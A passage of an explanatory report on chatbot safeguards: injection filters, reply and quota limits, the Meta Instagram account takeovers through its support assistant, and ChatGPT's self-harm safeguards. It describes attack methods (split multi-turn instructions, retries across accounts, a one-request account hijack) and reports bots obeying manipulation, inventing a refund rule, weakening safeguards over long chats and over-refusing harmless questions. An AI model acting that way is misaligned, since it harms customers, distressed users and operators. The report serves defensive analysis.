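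Even so, a rate of 0.05% is impressive, and it would mean about 500 refusals in a million messages. Such a low rate will be harder to achieve with an injection filter, because visitors to a library's bot rarely mention nerve agents but give it instructions all the time. A request to answer in Spanish is legitimate and a request to answer everything in rhyme may not be, and only the operator's rules distinguish the two.

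### Whether a filter that is right 99% of the time is useful

Willison's warning that a 99% defence fails once somebody finds the remaining 1% applies to filters in particular. A filter's 99% success rate is measured on one set of attacks, and attackers can try others. If they can retry, they will keep changing their message until it gets through. They can then reuse and share that message, and the filter may almost never stop it. Willison added that no number of automated tests could make him certain that such a message didn't exist.

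Later evidence supports him. In 2025, researchers who tailored their attacks to particular defences got past many that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks. That February, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its classifiers. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

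The demonstration also supports the main reply to Willison, that filters make attacks require more effort. The successes came after about 3,700 hours of work by 339 people, counting only those who passed at least one level. Conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the week. An operator that watches its traffic could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the filter, and update the filter when an attack gets through.

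Updating a filter can make it flag more legitimate messages, though. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a filter for web agents on the attacks that had beaten it. The attacks' success rate fell from 91.5% to zero against one agent and from 87.0% to zero against another. But when the researchers replaced the attacks with legitimate notices, the filter's false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the first agent and 76.7% for the second. The filter had apparently learned to flag the kind of pop-up in which the attacks appeared.

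Filters also work better in layers, because the next may catch a message that gets past the first. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a sample of their testers' prompts. With safety training alone, 14% of the prompts led to a detailed forbidden answer. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers usually overstates the total protection. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and the model obeys 10%, then 0.5% would succeed if the two failures were unrelated, but an unusual phrasing may get past both. Cunningham and colleagues found that a separate classifier's judgements differed more from their probe's than from another classifier's, and that combining the probe with a classifier protected better than combining two classifiers. A second filter is therefore most useful when it works differently from the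 first.

Willison's objection remains decisive for a bot that could do serious harm with one mistake, such as transferring a customer's money. If the worst outcome is a silly public reply, a filter that makes attacks harder and less likely to succeed has some value because many pranksters will give up, though a determined one can keep trying.

### Reading one message or the whole conversation

The filters that Shire and Kim tested receive one message at a time and keep nothing from earlier ones. Suppose a visitor tells the library's bot about a play in which a sea captain called Dewey runs a library. In the next message, the visitor asks how the captain would sign a letter, and in the third asks the bot to sign off that way from now on. The last message doesn't say what the signature is, and none of the three looks like an attack, so a filter that reads them separately has no reason to reject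 any of them. But the bot receives all three and may answer as Captain Dewey for the rest of the chat. Claims split over several messages got past the checks described in the previous section for the same reason.

A filter that reads the whole conversation might detect what a filter that reads only new messages would miss, but it has much more text to process. In the first section's library conversation, which has twenty requests, a filter that reads only new messages processes 360 tokens in total. One that also reads the earlier turns each time processes 15,560, about 43 times as many. The filter can avoid much of this work by storing and reusing its computations for text it has already read.

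Small classifiers may not be able to read a long conversation all at once. Those in Liu's comparison have limits of between 512 and 2,048 tokens. By the twentieth request, the library's transcript has 1,538 tokens, so a filter limited to 512 could read only the new message and the last six turns. It would have to check the rest in separate pieces, and might again miss a request spread across them.

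A low-compute filter that checks each message separately can't solve this by passing suspicious ones to a judge that uses more compute, because no single message is suspicious. The first stage must also consider the conversation. Anthropic's probe does this with almost no extra computation, because the activations it uses already reflect everything in the model's context. An operator that rents a model usually can't access these activations, so it would have to pay for a separate filter or rely on the model provider's.

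A filter can also check the chatbot's reply. A request whose parts look harmless often becomes recognisable when the model starts to answer it, and a filter on the reply would read "Captain Dewey" at the end of a message about opening hours. Cunningham and colleagues' single classifier for inputs and replies used 50% more compute than their separate input and reply classifiers, mainly because it used a larger model to read the replies.

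A filter that reads the whole conversation can also repeat a mistake. If it wrongly rejects the third message, that text is still in the history when it checks later messages, so it may reject everything until the visitor starts again. Removing the rejected message from the history avoids this. The history also has to be genuine, because any earlier turns a visitor forges will reach the filter as well as the chatbot.

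### Rejecting a message or answering part of it

When a filter rejects a message, the model never receives it. Shire and Kim point out that a refusal by the model is different, because the user can sometimes get past it by rephrasing and the model may avoid it by reasoning further. A visitor whose message is filtered can also rephrase, but only if the application explains what happened. An error message precise enough to help an honest visitor also shows an attacker what to change.

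Suppose a visitor asks when Saturday's story hour starts and adds that the bot should answer everything in rhyme from now on. A filter that rejects the message also blocks the question, so the visitor doesn't get the start time. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy can give the time without rhyming. This serves the visitor better, but the demand for rhyme stays in the model's context unless the application removes it.

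Rejecting retrieved text can cause a greater loss, because the visitor may not have written anything suspicious. If somebody hides an instruction in a comment under the library's events page, a filter that discards the whole page also discards the time of story hour. The application could instead check the page in sections and drop only the comment. Shorter sections preserve more of the useful text, but they make the filter more likely to miss an instruction split across two sections.

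A model that decides for itself what to reject may also leave harmless questions unanswered. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* describes tests in which researchers put several unrelated, harmless questions into one prompt. Models trained to resist prompt attacks answered far fewer questions from the second onwards, apparently because they had learned to treat later parts of a prompt as suspicious. Models without this training answered at a steady rate regardless of a question's position. A library visitor who asks about opening hours, parking and story hour in one message could get an answer only to the first.

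## Shop and support bots, and limits on what and how often they answer

Besides filtering which messages reach a bot, an operator can limit the length and number of its replies, the subjects it covers and the actions it can take. Each limit addresses a different harm and inconveniences honest users in a different way.

| Limit on | Harm it mainly addresses | What can still happen | Cost to honest users |
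|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a reply | Long harmful or expensive output | One damaging sentence | Answers cut short |
| Number of replies | Repeated attempts | An attack that works first time | Blocked follow-up questions |
| Subject | Free use of a paid model | Misuse within the subject | Refusals of reasonable questions nearby |
| Permitted actions | Real-world damage | Damaging words | Extra checks and slower service |

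### The Chevrolet, DPD and Rufus bots

Late in 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its sales bot to agree with everything the visitor said. The bot, which ran on ChatGPT, then agreed to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, according to Fast Company, though there are no reports that the visitor got the car.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, could not get its support bot to help with a missing parcel. He then got it to swear and to write a poem about a useless chatbot called DPD. The company blamed an error after a system update and switched off the part of the service that used AI.

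Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, had more serious problems between late 2025 and early 2026. In one test it refused to help find a basic item of clothing but listed places to get dangerous chemicals. In another it suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol. Reddit users used Rufus as a free general assistant and concluded that it ran on Anthropic's Claude, with a simple keyword filter to prevent such use. Fast Company's account of the computing costs comes from Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and the article cites no confirmation from Amazon of how Rufus worked. These details are therefore less certain than the general finding that Rufus answered questions unrelated to shopping.

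### The McDonald's and Chipotle stories

Two similar stories from 2026 are probably false. In March, a viral post claimed that Pepper, Chipotle's customer service bot, could write software. Later posts made the same claim about McDonald's bot, and one told readers to "Stop paying $20 a month for Claude". According to a summary by Grok on X, the McDonald's story got 1.6 million views.

The denial of the Chipotle story is the stronger of the two. Sally Evans, the company's external communications manager, told the trade publication CIO that somebody had photoshopped the post and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI. If she is right, no prompt could have made Pepper write a program.

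McDonald's denial comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Fast Company. According to this source, the company looked into the claim internally, found no sign that anyone had used its bot this way, and thought the screenshots and videos were fake. The Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, which suggests that people copied the claim without testing it. But Fast Company cites no published logs or independent tests for either company, and Rufus shows that a shop's bot can have this weakness.

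### Limits on reply length

An operator can use the system prompt to ask for short replies, but a manipulated model may ignore the instruction. The operator can also set a maximum number of tokens, and the service then cuts off any reply that reaches it, whatever the model was about to write.

Suppose the library's bot normally answers in under 100 tokens and the library sets a maximum of 300. A visitor who wants a 4,000-token computer program then needs at least 14 replies. If the library also allows each visitor only 20 replies a day, a visitor can get at most 6,000 tokens a day, compared with 80,000 if each reply could run to 4,000. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, the most one visitor can cost the library falls from 80 cents a day to 6 cents, not counting the text the model reads.

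A maximum reply length also makes it harder to get long harmful instructions out of a bot. It would not have helped the Chevrolet dealer or DPD, because a one-dollar offer or a swear word fits into a short reply.

The drawback is that the service cuts the text without regard to its meaning. If a washing machine company's bot lists eight repair steps and reaches the maximum after the sixth, the customer may not learn that the seventh was to reconnect the hose. If the model reasons before it answers, the maximum may include the reasoning, so a low maximum can leave no visible answer. The application can detect that a reply was too long and offer a link to the full instructions. Asking for short replies in the system prompt and setting the maximum well above the usual length make such cuts rare.

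### The arithmetic of retries

A limit on the number of replies restricts people who keep trying to attack the bot. The table extends the first section's calculation of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n is the number of independent attempts.

| Attempts | 1% chance per attempt | 0.1% chance per attempt |
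|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

With a quota of 50 replies a day, the same as Bing Chat's first daily limit, one persistent person has a 39% chance of success on the first day and reaches 300 attempts on the sixth. With a quota of five, the 300th attempt comes on day 60. The quota only delays success, but the delay gives the operator time to notice the attempts and respond, and many pranksters will lose interest.

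Opening more accounts removes much of this delay. With ten accounts and a quota of 50, the same person has 500 attempts a day, and the chance of success on the first day rises from 39% to 99%. With a quota of five, ten accounts raise that chance from 5% to 39%.

The operator can offset the ten accounts by making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, for example with a better-trained model. The chance that at least one of the 500 attempts succeeds, at 0.1% each, is then 39% again. Cutting the quota to a tenth would have the same effect, but honest users would also get only a tenth of the replies.

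Real attempts aren't independent, and people who learn from refusals do better than these figures suggest. But an average of 1% can also make retries look more dangerous than they are. Suppose one visitor in 100 knows a wording that always works, and the others know only wordings that never do. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but a random visitor who tries 300 times has only a 1% chance of success, not 95%. A quota achieves almost nothing here, because the visitor who knows the wording needs only one attempt. The operator can check its logs to see whether successes follow many failures or come from a few messages that people copy.

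### What to count, and whom a quota hurts

To enforce a quota, the application has to tell users apart. If it counts by browser, people can reset their count by clearing the browser's stored data. Counting by network address can treat a whole school as one user. Requiring a phone number makes extra accounts harder to open but puts off visitors who would rather stay anonymous.

The operator can instead limit the bot's total replies. This caps the bill no matter how many accounts someone opens, but a hostile user can use up the allowance and leave everyone else without answers.

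Quotas also block follow-up questions. A customer with a missing parcel may need to give a tracking number, correct a misunderstanding and ask what to do next. Every vague or wrong answer uses up another reply, so the customers who get the worst help are the most affected by the quota. An operator can reduce this problem by counting only messages that a filter flagged or the model refused, although filter errors would still use up some honest users' allowance.

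In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a chat when a user persisted with abusive or extremely harmful requests despite the model's attempts to redirect the conversation. Anthropic said it did this mainly for the possible welfare of the model. The feature does little to prevent retries, because the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message.

### Limits on subject

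A subject limit can discourage people from using a company's bot as a free general assistant even if it sometimes fails, because anyone hoping to replace a $20 subscription needs the bot to answer nearly every time. If a bot broke its subject limit once in 16 requests, about the average for such rules in McCauley and colleagues' tests, few programmers would rely on it. It would still produce plenty of embarrassing screenshots, since each one requires only a single success.

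This changes if one successful message takes over the bot for the rest of the conversation, because the user can then ask for anything until the chat ends. A turn cap makes the user start again, so it limits free use as well as contamination.

The strictest way to limit a bot's subjects is to let it choose only from answers written by staff. Nobody can make such a bot write code, but it also can't answer a question the staff didn't foresee. Operators who use a language model usually describe the permitted subjects in the system prompt, and some add a filter.

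Reasonable questions often fall just outside the permitted subjects. A visitor might ask the library's bot which buses stop outside, or whether a novel would suit a ten-year-old, and a bot told to discuss only opening hours and loans may refuse both. The operator can review the refused questions, find those that desk staff would have answered, and add their subjects to the prompt. For the rest, the bot can give a phone number instead of just refusing. The reports about Rufus suggest that a bot can be both too strict and too lax, since it refused a question about clothing and answered one about dangerous chemicals.

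Limiting a bot to one subject doesn't stop it from causing harm within that subject. The Chevrolet bot was there to discuss car prices. Air Canada's support bot was also on its subject when it told a customer about a discount rule that didn't exist. The customer bought full-price tickets expecting a partial refund, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that the bot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a Canadian civil tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible.

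The Air Canada ruling shows that a bot's words can cost its operator money even if the bot can't take any action. Nobody had attacked that bot, though, and a court might be less sympathetic to a visitor who had manipulated a bot into making an absurd offer. A safer design has the application insert prices and refund rules from records that only staff can edit.

### Stolen Instagram accounts in May 2026

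Meta's support assistant could act on users' accounts as well as answer questions. Meta launched it worldwide on Facebook and Instagram in March to give round-the-clock help with problems such as updating a password (Meta, 2026). The product page, *Customer support*, advertises that it can take action for users directly and help them regain access to their accounts.

At the end of May, hackers began sharing videos on Telegram that showed how to take over other people's Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes how a hacker named an account and asked the assistant, in one short, polite request, to link it to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address and, once the hacker had entered it, offered a password reset. The hacker never had to prove ownership of the account (The Indian Express, 2026).

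The stolen accounts included the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, which began posting messages mocking President Trump. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000. Hackers got into 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Short user names can sell for large sums.

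The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. The attacks may have begun earlier. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a claim by the security blog CyberSec Guru that people on Telegram mentioned the method in late March.

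Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that used it. Meta says the hackers could log in only to accounts without it, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers said their method failed against accounts that had it. The Decoder's claim that the hackers bypassed it entirely is probably wrong.

### Why the check belonged in the account system

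A shorter memory would not have protected these accounts, because the request didn't depend on earlier messages. A limit on reply length would not have helped either, since the damage came from an action the assistant took, not from the text of its reply. Account recovery was one of the assistant's permitted subjects, so a subject limit would not have blocked the request.

A quota could have slowed a hacker stealing many accounts, but each theft needed only one conversation. The 20,225 breaches in the 44 days before Meta discovered the flaw averaged about 460 a day, which could easily go unnoticed among genuine password resets on a service as large as Instagram.

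An input filter would have had little to detect, because the wording of the message could not show who was asking. An owner who had lost access to an old email address might send exactly the same message as the hacker.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the fault was in separate code, which did not properly check that the email address a user supplied matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent reset links to strangers' addresses. A safer recovery process would work like this:

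1. The assistant gives the account name to the recovery program.
2. The program looks up the email address already on file.
3. The program sends the reset link only to that address.
4. If the user wants to change the address, the program first requires confirmation from the old address or from a device the owner has already verified.

Even if the assistant misunderstands the user or accepts a false claim, it won't send a link to the wrong person. David C's recommended rule for prompt injection leads to the same design. If the model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it processes, an assistant talking to somebody who hasn't logged in can't change the account's email address.

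Developers had this advice before the attacks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends that developers make the systems a model connects to check every request against security rules, instead of leaving the decision to the model. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives similar advice to app developers.

An operator can set different rules for different actions. The library's bot could give anyone the opening hours, but renew loans only for logged-in borrowers and cancel fines only with staff approval. OWASP similarly recommends that an application that writes social media posts have the user approve each post before it appears.

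### Whether this was prompt injection

Commentators disagreed about whether the attack was prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step. The Decoder called it prompt injection at its core, because a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one. The Indian Express also used the term.

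Willison's view fits the usual definition better. Meta wanted its assistant to help people who asked to recover an account, and no published evidence shows that the hackers overrode an instruction to do otherwise. Meta also says the tool "functioned as intended". The Decoder could reply that Meta didn't want to give accounts to strangers, but by that standard almost any fraudulent request to a bot would be a prompt injection, even one that would also deceive a human employee.

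The name matters because it affects which remedy people look for. Training a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's would not help if the operator's instructions allowed the request. The two sides propose similar remedies. The Decoder also says that the system should have had a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address. It describes the assistant as a confused deputy, much as David C describes language models in general.

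Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that people can trick bots in much the same way they trick human support staff. A check in the account system works in both cases, because it applies even if the employee or bot has been tricked.

### Meta's response and the cost of stricter checks

Meta's letter says that on the day the company identified the attack, it disabled the support tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the tool had generated. It also made affected users verify their identity before logging in again. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, adds that Meta was checking its other chatbots.

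News reports don't fully agree about the repair. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the flaw. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the problem fixed on 1 June, but that more users reported losing their accounts the next day and hackers claimed the method still worked. The users' and hackers' claims don't prove that it did, because some owners may have noticed an earlier theft late, and people selling stolen accounts have a reason to exaggerate.

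The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw record a decision to pause one experiment (a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords) and leave all other products on. This experiment may be the tool that the letter describes as disabled, but the published quotations aren't enough to confirm it.

Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not to blame. That fairly describes the missing check, but Meta had also chosen to let an automated assistant start password resets for people who had not logged in. Once the check failed, the assistant could repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

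Stricter checks make recovery harder for owners who really have lost access to their old email address. They need another way to prove who they are, and CyberSec Guru, quoted by Krebs on Security, says that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks. Some victims of the attack told 404 Media that they could not reach a human.

Automation may have helped some of these owners. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada rose by more than 30% in relative terms that year, with the help of AI. Meta doesn't give the starting rate, and a 30% relative increase could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. The figure also predates the worldwide launch in March 2026, so it doesn't reflect that launch's effects. Later in 2026, Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen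 AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reported that Meta planned to extend the same function to more countries.

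## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

The defences described so far mostly treat old messages as a risk and drop them early, which can be the wrong approach when a user is in distress. People who talk to ChatGPT about suicide are usually not attacking it, and something they wrote an hour ago may be the only sign that their next request is dangerous.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

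In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it gave him harmful instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that his misuse of it contributed. Outsiders can't check either account against the chat logs, which remain sealed.

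Other cases followed. By February 2026 a court had joined several of them in a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October.

On 26 August 2025, in the same month as the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

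OpenAI gave no measurements and did not explain the cause. Its description resembles the drift that Lu and colleagues later found in therapy-like conversations with other models. The company also admitted that its classifiers sometimes rated a message as less serious than it was and failed to block the reply. This could happen in a conversation of any length.

In the same statement, OpenAI said it was looking for ways to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. The company therefore had two problems that called for opposite remedies, since a long history could weaken the safeguards but a new chat could hide signs of danger from an earlier one.

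### The October 2025 update

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote example answers and rated replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader scored the new version as 91% compliant with the company's policy, compared with 77% for the August version. On a narrower test of whether the model withheld self-harm instructions, the score rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

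OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from real-world scenarios that were likely to make the model fail, in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". This could mean 95% of replies or 95% of whole conversations. If it means replies, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure.

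Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, the share of 20-reply conversations with at least one failure would fall from 95% to 18%. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so the real shares would be lower, but even a 99% rate leaves some risk for people who talk to the bot for hours.

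OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on about 800 million users at the time.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what a good reply is. In a comparison of 630 replies about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But across the company's mental health tests, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

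### How safety summaries work

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to carry a warning from one chat to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls these notes safety summaries. They work roughly as follows:

1. A user writes something that suggests a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others.
2. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes a short factual note about it.
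3. The system keeps the note for a limited time.
4. If a serious safety concern arises later and the note is relevant to it, the system adds the note to ChatGPT's context.
5. ChatGPT, which OpenAI has trained to use such notes, responds more carefully. It may try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative.

Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier text it should draw on and how long the note should influence replies. The company did not state this period in its announcement. It said the notes are not meant for personalisation or general long-term memory.

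A safety summary, unlike one meant to save space, keeps the warning and leaves out almost everything else. This might also help with the problem OpenAI described in August 2025, because the model can receive the warning without the hundreds of messages that might have weakened its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't claim this benefit and hasn't published results comparing a safety summary with the full transcript.

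### The size of the improvement

OpenAI tested the May update on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. The last column of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming they are relative gains.

| Test | Risk | Improvement in safe responses | Highest possible rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
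| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The wording suggests relative gains, but OpenAI published no starting rates. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate can't have been above 67%, because a 50% gain would then take it past 100%. Before the update, ChatGPT must therefore have missed the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations tested. If OpenAI meant percentage points, ChatGPT must have missed it in at least half.

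That differs from the 95% reliability OpenAI had claimed seven months earlier, probably because the tests measured different things. In the October tests, users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The May tests included later requests whose meaning depended on what the user had said before. A model can become good at refusing explicit requests and still fail to detect harmful ones that look innocent.

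Safety summaries probably don't explain the gains within a single conversation, because the earlier messages can still be in the context. OpenAI had also retrained the model to connect warning signs across a conversation. It announced the training and the summaries together, so the figures for several conversations don't show how much the summaries contributed on their own.

OpenAI also evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had small flaws or that a few were badly wrong. In the extreme case where every note scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1. All these results come from OpenAI's internal tests.

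### Earlier messages as evidence of intent

Suppose a man's first message to the library's bot says that he wants to hurt the librarian who fined him. Twelve messages later, he asks what time the staff leave. If the application keeps the whole history, the model has good reason not to answer. With a five-turn cap or a ten-message window, the threat is no longer in the context, and the model receives what looks like an ordinary question about the library.

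OpenAI also justifies its summaries by arguing that a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something very different after signs of distress or harmful intent. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tests whether models use such context, with 100 four-turn conversations in which judging the current request safely requires the earlier turns. In some, a pronoun refers to something risky the user mentioned earlier. In others, the user splits a dangerous request across several messages.

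Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, found that this remains a weakness. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Recent models almost never encouraged or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as by helping to write a farewell note. That request may be harmless if the user is moving abroad, so the model has to use the rest of the conversation to recognise when it isn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access for the study, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

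More disclosures can help a model recognise danger. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the model it tested acknowledged the risk in only 27% of first replies to users who mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The odds of acknowledgement rose by 62% with roughly every two further turns, as users revealed more. One such increase would raise the rate from 27% to about 37%.

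But the same history can make a model less safe. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same transcript, in which a fictional user, played by a researcher, became convinced over 116 turns that reality was a simulation. The models then answered test messages with none, part or all of this history in their context, and people rated the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the history grew. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 intervened more strongly, often by drawing on the established relationship, for example by taking responsibility for earlier replies that had encouraged the delusion. The paper says a model can treat earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

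*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found less encouraging results in real conversations. The researchers collected transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusion-linked behaviour with more history, although it did much better overall than the models in the original transcripts.

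These studies don't settle how often extra history helps. Nicholls and colleagues used one invented user whose beliefs escalated obviously, which may have made the danger easier to recognise. Moore and colleagues used messier, real histories, but they came from a small group of people whose conversations had been selected as harmful, and the language model that scored the replies was only 77.9% accurate. Both results are compatible with OpenAI's argument if a model has to learn to use old messages as evidence. Keeping the messages lets a model use them this way, but without the right training it may continue the conversation in the same direction.

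Earlier text can also make a dangerous request seem legitimate. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how an assistant's stored memories of a user can have this effect. If an application has saved a note that someone is a nurse, the model may be more willing to answer that person's question about overdoses, whether or not the note is true. One proposed remedy is to briefly remind the model that the request and memories together might lower its caution.

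### Privacy, wrong notes and excessive caution

A safety summary records something about a person's mental health or violent thoughts, which they may have told a chatbot because they didn't want to tell anybody else. They may also expect a new chat to be a fresh start. In August 2025 OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Keeping the summaries for a short time and using them only for serious concerns reduces the intrusion, but OpenAI did not say whether users can read, correct or delete them. An anonymous public bot would also have to track its visitors to connect their separate chats.

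An incorrect note could also carry over into a user's later conversations. If a novelist asks for help with a suicidal character, or someone pastes in a suicidal friend's message to ask how to respond, a careless summary might attribute the character's or friend's thoughts to the user. In later conversations, the model would have only the note, without the original text that could correct it.

As with input filters, most alarms can be false when real cases are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease. Its safety summaries are partly protected, because a mistaken note should have no effect unless a serious concern also arises later.

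In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with safety summaries and those written without them. This is good evidence that the summaries don't make ChatGPT worse for most people. But the tests could easily miss harm to the few users whose summaries are mistaken, since even a serious effect on one conversation in a thousand would barely change an average.

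A cautious reply can also be unkind. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 about equally safe with simulated users who were delusional and distressed, but Claude was more dismissive. Asking what a request is for may be better than refusing or assuming the worst. Models in an OpenAI test with 1,215 synthetic conversations had improved overall but still struggled to ask for the right context and to judge how urgent a situation was, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*.

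### Alerts, crisis support and reminders to take breaks

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adult users name someone for OpenAI to alert if its systems detect a serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review each case first, with a target of one hour, and the alert contains no transcript, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Human review should catch some false alarms, but it means that a stranger may read a very private conversation.

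Parents can receive similar alerts about teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs. These alerts have not always worked, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report of such failures in October 2026. That month Common Sense Media, a child safety group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI has since announced further limits on weapons information for under-18s and promised a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

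Other developers use related methods. Anthropic told Axios that its classifiers recognise signs of a crisis and offer support during the conversation (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026). Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents when teenagers repeatedly searched for suicide-related terms. This alert also depends on a record of earlier searches.

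The mildest measure is a suggestion to take a break. ChatGPT was already encouraging breaks during very long sessions in August 2025, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, still lists this among its safeguards. A reminder interferes much less than Bing Chat's cap did because the user can ignore it, but a distressed person may be especially likely to do so. It also leaves the context unchanged, so a user who returns to the same chat an hour later resumes with the same transcript, including the warning signs and any replies that had begun to go wrong.
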